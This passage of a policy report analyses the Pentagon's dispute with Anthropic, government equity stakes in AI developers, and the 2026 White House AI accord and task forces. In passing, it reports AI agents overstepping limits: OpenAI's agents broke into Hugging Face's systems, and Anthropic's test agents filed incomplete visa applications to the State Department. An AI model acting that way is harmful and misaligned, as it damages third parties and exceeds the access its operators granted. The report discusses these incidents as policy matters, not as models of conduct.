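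But Anthropic did not give in, and Lin blocked the part of the punishment that threatened the company most. In November, Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq at a value of almost $2 trillion. This shows that a developer can lose the Pentagon as a customer and still prosper, though it may be poor evidence of what the full boycott would have done, since investors knew a court had stopped it.

Officials also still wanted Anthropic's models. American forces kept using Claude in Iran after the break, as the phase-out allowed. In April the company announced Mythos, a model skilled at finding weaknesses in software, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. According to news reports cited by Lin, the NSA had begun using Mythos, although it is part of the department that had declared the company a supply chain risk. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted by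 Freedom Bunker, Michael said the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities" but still regarded Anthropic as a supply chain risk. He had earlier called Mythos "a separate national security moment".

Lin thought the government had contradicted itself. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security under one law and as a threat to it under another. A company could be both, because a supplier that the military cannot easily replace would also do the most harm by refusing. But the memorandum justifying the designation was largely about sabotage rather than the military's dependence on Anthropic.

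The evidence therefore supports a limited version of Melman's view. The Pentagon could set the conditions for its own purchases and find other companies to meet them, but it could not make Anthropic change its product. The government as a whole also did not treat Anthropic as an enemy.

### Whether the coalition closed around the gap

OpenAI, Google and xAI reached agreements to put their models on classified networks soon after Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon added more companies in 2026. Like Google's departure from Maven, Anthropic's refusal changed who supplied the military and perhaps delayed some work, but there is no sign that it reduced what the military wanted to do with AI.

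On this reading, an arrangement can sustain itself even though no single company in it is safe. Under Kurth's theory, Anthropic should have had more protection as an established supplier, since it had been the first frontier developer on classified networks. But Kurth was writing about bombers and missiles, which are harder to buy from another supplier than AI models are.

The other companies may not have simply complied. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes principles OpenAI published in July. OpenAI says its contracts prohibit using its technology to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions. The first two prohibitions closely resemble the limits that led the Pentagon to reject Anthropic.

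If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted from one company much of what it had refused another, which would strengthen Lin's finding that the Pentagon was punishing public criticism. But OpenAI's clauses may leave officials to decide what counts as surveillance or as directing a weapon. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater", though he was an angry competitor. The blacked-out oversight section might show which reading is right, but until someone publishes it, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of the contract.

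OpenAI's lead for national security strategic initiatives, Caroline Zier, was previously deputy chief of staff to a secretary of defence. Her career fits Mills's description of people moving between the same few institutions. Her experience may also help OpenAI write limits that the military will accept, so it is unclear from her appointment which side gained.

Congress, the third party in the iron triangle, played almost no part. Hegseth sent committees the letters that the law requires but did not tell them what less drastic measures the Pentagon had considered. Legislators had no local factories to protect, since the military could replace one company's software with another's. The coalition here consisted mainly of officials and the developers they chose, so a secretary could change its membership more easily than if the companies had been aircraft makers.

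### Whether open conflict disproves it

The opposing argument is that members of a real coalition would not sue each other. Anthropic sued its largest potential military customer and won a ruling that the government had violated the First Amendment. Much of the industry took Anthropic's side. The case record lists TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology associations filed jointly. In the California case, trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process.

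Employees of competing companies supported Anthropic too. In the California case, 38 people who worked for major AI companies told the court that the government's actions could discourage experts from discussing the risks of AI. Staff of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit. Other supporters there included 149 former judges, former service secretaries, the libertarian Cato Institute and a group of Catholic theologians.

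This is strong evidence against the idea of a united elite that settles its quarrels in private. Mills might have replied that the quarrel was secondary and that its participants agreed on the larger matter of arming the military with AI. Amodei did agree with much of this, writing that private companies do not make military decisions, and Anthropic's remaining terms allowed many military uses. But the parties could not agree on using AI to watch Americans or to kill without human control, which is hardly a secondary question.

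The protests had less effect on what companies did. OpenAI and Google staff signed their brief in a personal capacity, and their employers had already taken or were negotiating the work that Anthropic gave up. Google signed its classified-network agreement despite an open letter from its employees, who could embarrass the company or resign but could not decide whether it signed.

The courts limited how officials could punish a supplier. Neither ruled on whether the military may use AI to analyse data on Americans in bulk or let it choose and attack targets by itself. Lin said that the Pentagon could select another vendor. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would therefore have left the military free to use another company's model for the purposes Anthropic had refused to allow.

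Lin's ruling still protects a developer that criticises the Pentagon in public from losing its business with everyone else. If that protection holds, outsiders will have at least one informed source that does not depend on military approval. The D.C. Circuit's decision weakens it, because a company that trains its models to reflect its objections may now lose military work as a result. The dispute is evidence against a coalition of all the companies and officials, but a smaller coalition of those who accept the terms remains possible.

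### Who should set the limits

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Despite the insults around it, this is a serious objection to Anthropic's position. Voters cannot remove Amodei, but they elected the president Hegseth serves, and Congress can question Hegseth and cut his budget. A company can also change its terms whenever its interests change, as OpenAI and Google did when they dropped their bans on military work.

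Michael also told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. Lin treated the exchange as an offer to be flexible, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. Even so, the Pentagon had good reason to refuse such an arrangement, because a commander who had to call a supplier during an operation would be sharing a decision with it.

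One reply is that refusing to sell restricts only the seller. Anthropic could withhold Claude, but it could not stop the Pentagon from using another model, and it offered to help with the change. Hegseth's order reached much further, since it restricted whom thousands of private businesses could trade with. Anthropic's two limits had also been in its terms for two years before officials called them unacceptable.

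The phrase "all lawful uses" also gives voters less control than it seems to. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) reports that Congress has done very little to regulate military AI. The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons but does not ban those that can fire without human involvement. The military also buys large collections of data about Americans without a judge's approval. When Congress has written few rules, a promise to use AI lawfully leaves most decisions about its use to the officials who made the promise.

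OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, and that companies should help inform such decisions but not make them alone. A law would answer Hegseth's objection better than any company's terms, because voters could replace the legislators who wrote it. It would also bind every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid the limit by switching suppliers.

The reply to Hegseth holds only while the Pentagon can buy from another developer. If Claude were far better than every other model, Anthropic's terms would amount to a veto over military policy, and his objection would be much harder to answer. If the government merged the developers into one project, the opposite problem would arise, because no company would be left that could refuse the government.

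## Public stakes in AI firms and who supervises them, 2025 to 2026

The simplest way for a government to share an AI company's interests, without merging it with its rivals, is to own some of its stock. From August 2025 the Trump administration took stakes in dozens of companies, and in 2026 officials and executives discussed doing the same with frontier AI developers. The government was therefore deciding how closely to supervise companies it might soon profit from.

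### From rescuing Intel to courting Nvidia

In August 2025 Trump called on Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chip maker Intel, to resign over past ties to China. Days later he announced that the government would take a stake in the company. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*, the government received 9.9 percent for $8.9 billion, all of it federal support that Intel had already won but not yet received. Intel described the holding as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights.

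The deal partly fit Kurth's bail-out imperative, since Intel was in trouble and the government wanted to keep an American maker of advanced chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that a stake in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, was not under discussion because he did not think Nvidia needed financial support. The Slovak magazine Trend reported his remarks in *USA neuvažujú o podiele v Nvidii, zamerať sa chcú na kľúčové odvetvia*.

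In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that the federal government might provide a "backstop", or guarantee, for borrowing to build AI data centres. Lenders charge less for guaranteed loans because taxpayers would cover the loss if the company failed, and the guarantee gives the government a reason to prevent that failure. Friar withdrew the remark within hours. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a bailout because other developers could take a failed company's place, an argument that would be much weaker after a merger between developers.

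The government kept buying shares in other industries. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* uses a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. The companies include producers of rare earths and lithium and a second chip maker, GlobalFoundries. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, told CBS News that the administration had acquired the stakes without approval from Congress. By contrast, Congress authorised the bank rescues of 2008.

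On 1 December 2026 Semafor reported that Trump was seriously considering a stake in Nvidia, although he had not raised it with the company. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* adds that the mechanism was unclear, because Nvidia had no comparable grants for the government to convert into shares. Nvidia was also thriving, so the reason for federal ownership had apparently shifted in fifteen months from helping a weak company to earning money.

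President Trump already had influence over Nvidia, although the government owned no stake in it. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November, after disclosing a relationship with a Chinese technology executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang has said he does not believe she worked for it. The board reinstated him on 23 November, after Trump personally reached out and officials gave assurances that his return posed no security risk, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*.

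### Proposals to share the profits

In early June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist from Vermont, proposed that the government take a 50 percent stake in AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The same week the news site NOTUS reported that Trump administration officials were also considering taking stakes. Trump confirmed this on 5 June, saying that the public could become "a partner with the companies". He said that his and Sanders's economic ideas "aren't that far apart".

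*US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a CNBC report that White House officials had been discussing such stakes with Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to the government to finance a fund for the public. OpenAI had proposed a similar "Public Wealth Fund" in April. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cites a July Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5 percent of its equity to US sovereign funds.

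Companies might offer shares because they expect harsher measures otherwise. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes pressure from Trump's own supporters, who were angry about lost jobs and the power of a few unelected technologists. A developer that gave away 5% of its equity might weaken support for Sanders's plan to take half, and would give the government a reason to want the company's share price to rise.

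The Wall Street Journal reported in November that the administration planned to name more than two dozen American companies as AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*. Champions could receive faster export licences, help with business abroad and access to federal financing, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*. Anthropic's reported inclusion is surprising because the Pentagon still regarded the company as a supply chain risk. It suggests that the Commerce Department, which runs the programme, did not share the Pentagon's objections.

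| Arrangement | Date | Status, from reports up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 percent of Intel | August 2025 | In force, by agreement with Intel |
| Federal guarantee for data-centre borrowing | November 2025 | Suggested by an OpenAI executive, who withdrew it |
| Half of the leading developers | June 2026 | Proposal from one senator |
| Shares donated by developers | June 2026 | Talks confirmed by Trump; no announced deal |
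| 5 percent from each leading company | July 2026 | Reported as Altman's idea |
| National champions | November 2026 | Existing programme; the list of companies only reported |
| Stake in Nvidia | December 2026 | Reported as under consideration |

### Regulator, buyer and shareholder

The government has a conflict of interest when it owns shares in an AI developer that it also regulates. Suppose it owns 5 percent of a developer worth $1 trillion, a stake of $50 billion. Issuing a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the government $5 billion.

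The government's stake doesn't change what the rule costs society. Shareholders lose $100 billion either way, and a careful regulator would already have weighed that loss against the harm the rule prevents. But the stake makes the government bear a twentieth of the loss, and a president who had taken credit for the gains would have to explain it.

Taxes already give the government a larger interest in the company than the shares do. Suppose the company pays the full federal rate of 21 percent on its profits and investors value what it keeps after tax at $1 trillion. Its future tax payments are then worth about $266 billion on the same basis. A rule that cut its profits by a tenth would cost the Treasury about $27 billion in tax, more than five times the $5 billion loss on the shares. Another $5 billion might not deter a government that regulates companies despite such tax losses.

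But shares encourage favouritism more than taxes do. If a customer leaves one American company for another that is equally profitable, the Treasury still collects about the same tax, but an investor in the first company loses money. Suppose the government owns 5 percent of one developer and none of its rival, and is awarding a contract that would raise the winner's value by $20 billion. Choosing the company it partly owns would add $1 billion to the value of the government's stake, even if the rival had the better model. DeHaven compared such a government to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams".

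Altman's reported idea would reduce this favouritism by giving the government the same share of every leading developer. But officials would then have a reason to protect those developers from newcomers, and a strict rule would cost the government more because it would affect all of them. If the government held 5% of each of five developers worth $1 trillion apiece, a rule that cut their values by a tenth would cost it $25 billion.

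A similar conflict arose in August 2025, although no shares were involved. The Financial Times, Bloomberg and The New York Times reported that Nvidia and another chip maker, AMD, had agreed to give the government part of their revenue from China, 15 percent in AMD's case. According to Finansavisen's *Nvidia* (2025), Huang reached the agreement at the White House, and the Commerce Department began issuing the necessary export licences two days later. The New York Times estimated that the deals could bring in more than $2 billion. The government restricts these exports for security reasons, and a payment does not reduce the security risk. However, Nvidia had said in July that the administration had promised to allow the sales, so the payment may not have decided the matter.

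A government that owns shares also knows about future rules and contracts before other investors do. Trump told CNBC in November that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems, such as accusations of insider trading. He also has a personal conflict of interest, since financial disclosures show that he holds tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares. The White House says outside institutions manage those shares independently.

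Even a government with no shares in AI companies may not want to slow them down. *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* (Smith, 2025) cites an official who said Trump's interest in AI grew when he saw how much the companies could spend. A large carmaker might promise to invest $5 billion or $10 billion, while the AI companies could spend many times that. Many in the administration believed AI was producing virtually all of the country's economic growth. If so, a stake would mostly strengthen an interest officials already had.

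### The case for owning a share

Supporters of public ownership argue that it would bring in money and give the public some control. Bloomberg News reported that the government's Intel stake was worth $36 billion in April 2026, a paper gain of $27 billion in about eight months. The gain equals roughly $200 for each of the country's 130 million households, though it could disappear before the government sells.

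Stakes in AI developers could be worth much more. Five percent of five companies worth $1 trillion each would come to $250 billion. A fund that paid out 4 percent of that each year would give every household about $77, or about $770 if the government owned half of each company, as Sanders wants. The argument for public stakes would be stronger if AI replaced much paid work, because income would move from workers to shareholders and the government would collect less tax on wages.

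A dividend would also change the politics described by the iron triangle. Taxpayers finance a weapons programme but receive none of the profits, whereas households with an AI dividend would gain when the companies grew. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, and the size of the payment has become a major issue in state elections. An AI dividend could give voters a modest reason to oppose rules that reduced it, but it could also make more people pay attention to how the companies behave.

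How much control a public stake gives depends on its terms. In 2025 the government acquired a "golden share" in US Steel that lets it veto some corporate decisions, while its much more valuable stake in Intel is passive. Congress could therefore authorise a veto over dangerous decisions by an AI developer without giving the government a share of the developer's profits. This would avoid most of the shareholder conflict but raise no revenue.

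The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that a few executives control a dangerous technology that is becoming part of the security state, and that the public should take over their companies completely, without compensation. He regards this as a question of sovereignty. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property, so courts would probably reject the part of his plan that denies payment.

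Full public ownership would remove private profit, but the same executive branch would run the developer, buy its products and supervise it. Hegseth could not force Anthropic to drop its two limits on military use, but if the government had held a majority of the shares, it could have appointed directors willing to replace Amodei. Public control would therefore depend on what Congress and the courts could still demand of the executive branch.

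The government can give up shares more easily than a laboratory or a weapons factory. The Treasury sold its last shares in General Motors in December 2013, about four years after rescuing the company. Congress could put AI shares in an independent fund, forbid its managers to discuss rules or contracts with officials, and set a deadline for selling the shares. No law sets up such an arrangement for the stakes the government has acquired since 2025.

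### Promises the companies can withdraw

In 2026, the administration relied on voluntary cooperation for AI safety. An order that Trump signed on 2 June did not compel companies to share information about their newest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies met officials at the White House to settle how the government would treat frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the resulting rules remained private and that smaller developers were unhappy. This secrecy makes it hard for newcomers to prepare to meet the rules.

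The companies made their promises public on 29 September, when leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the four layers of control in the one-page document:

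- internal controls to monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that these controls work and fix any problems
- an independent outside auditor to assess the controls
- an independent committee of the company's board to oversee the work and receive the auditor's reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes. Executives from Microsoft and Palantir attended the meeting without signing. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the text, which allows only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law as the technology develops.

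The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies also choose and pay the auditors who check their financial accounts, but a body Congress created in 2002 inspects the auditors of public companies, and the law requires those companies to publish their audited accounts. Auditors under the accord report to a committee of the AI developer's board. The accord gives them no power to make the developer act on the problems they find, even serious ones.

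The promises may still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can sue companies for deceiving the public. It might have a case against a company that announced an independent audit and never carried one out. A case against a company that hired an undemanding auditor would be harder, because the company would technically have kept its word.

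In early December, the signatories' main deadlines were still ahead. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House announced after a meeting on 3 December that the signatories would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and aim to hold each board committee's first meeting by 31 January 2027. Minimum standards for internal controls were also due by 31 January.

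Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than an occasional audit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged to match it. Evaluators working inside a laboratory could notice a problem during training, before an auditor received the finished model. But they need the company's permission to be there, and the pledges did not legally require either company to let them stay.

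Cooperation on safety can also look like a cartel. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, and plaintiffs had already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development. Rivals may need to agree on precautions that none would take alone, but in private meetings they could also agree on standards that suit companies their size, and the public would struggle to tell those standards from needed precautions.

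### Supervision by the government's buyers

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. Kupor was previously managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the group has no statutory authority. It adopted its charter in mid-October, as *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported, and had 120 days, until February 2027, to advise the president.

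Involving security officials makes sense because, as OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out, the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in biological and nuclear weapons that no private company can match. A consumer agency probably couldn't tell whether a model had given someone useful advice on making a pathogen. But the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon also buy AI models, so the people best able to find some dangers work for departments that want to keep using the product.

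Michael has the most awkward position. He leads the group's committee on reporting and response, and his work includes setting up a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards), according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. He also runs the Pentagon's technology office and wrote the memorandum describing Anthropic as a hostile party. A developer might hesitate to report a weakness to an official who could use it as grounds for dropping the company.

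Clayton has promised firm supervision. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he said a company is responsible if its product hacks someone's website. He cited a case, first reported by The New York Times, in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. He said officials had immediately told the company to help the affected organisations and prevent a repeat.

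A call from the head of American intelligence may get a company's attention, but the public does not learn from it what standard the company broke. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Its charter raises the possibility of a legal duty to report security incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Without a law, the next president could dissolve the group, and this one could tell it to leave a favoured company alone.

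In early November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force of its own. According to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, its main purpose is to prevent foreign actors and fraudsters from compromising or misusing American AI. The task force would do more to protect AI developers' technology than to supervise the companies.

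### Checks outside the partnership

The FTC has stronger legal powers than the Super Intelligence Force because it can demand documents and sue. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The inquiry therefore began before the companies signed the accord.

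The FTC is less independent of the president than of the companies. Ferguson helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, and Clayton has said that the FTC or the Justice Department would enforce the law against AI companies. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, which removed the members most likely to object if the White House wanted a case dropped. The FTC, the Justice Department and the Force are formally separate, but a president determined to protect a company could influence all three. In the earlier calculation about exposing abuses, they would therefore count as far fewer than three independent bodies.

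Congress can investigate without the president's permission. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections and were expected to take over the committees in January 2027. Hawley would lose the chairmanship that lets him direct an inquiry, but Democrats would have a stronger motive to investigate a Republican administration. Some Democrats had already asked for documents about its stakes in mining companies, and DeHaven expected them to pursue the equity stakes in particular.

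Legislators have interests of their own, including an interest in the money that AI companies and investors spend on elections. They can also keep information from one another. When two House committees questioned Huang in private in early December, they admitted only their own chairmen and ranking members. The leaders of the Intelligence Committee had expected to attend, and its senior Democrat, Jim Himes, warned that their absence could delay "getting to the truth" on national security. Investigations can make facts public, but Congress would still have to pass a law to impose lasting requirements based on the findings.

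Some states have already passed such laws. Crowell & Moring reports that Illinois requires safety audits and that California has created a process for validating AI auditors. These laws address two weaknesses of the accord. A developer cannot withdraw from a state's audit requirement, and validation could make it harder to rely on an unqualified auditor. Neither state needs the Pentagon's approval, and the president cannot dismiss state officials.

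California has a financial interest in the companies too, since it collects income tax from their employees and investors. State auditors would probably also have little access to versions of a model built for classified military networks. And a state can enforce its law only while Congress and the courts allow it to. Congress could override state AI rules with a weaker national standard, or make independent evaluation a federal duty, as the FRONTIER Act would do. That bill was still before Congress in October.
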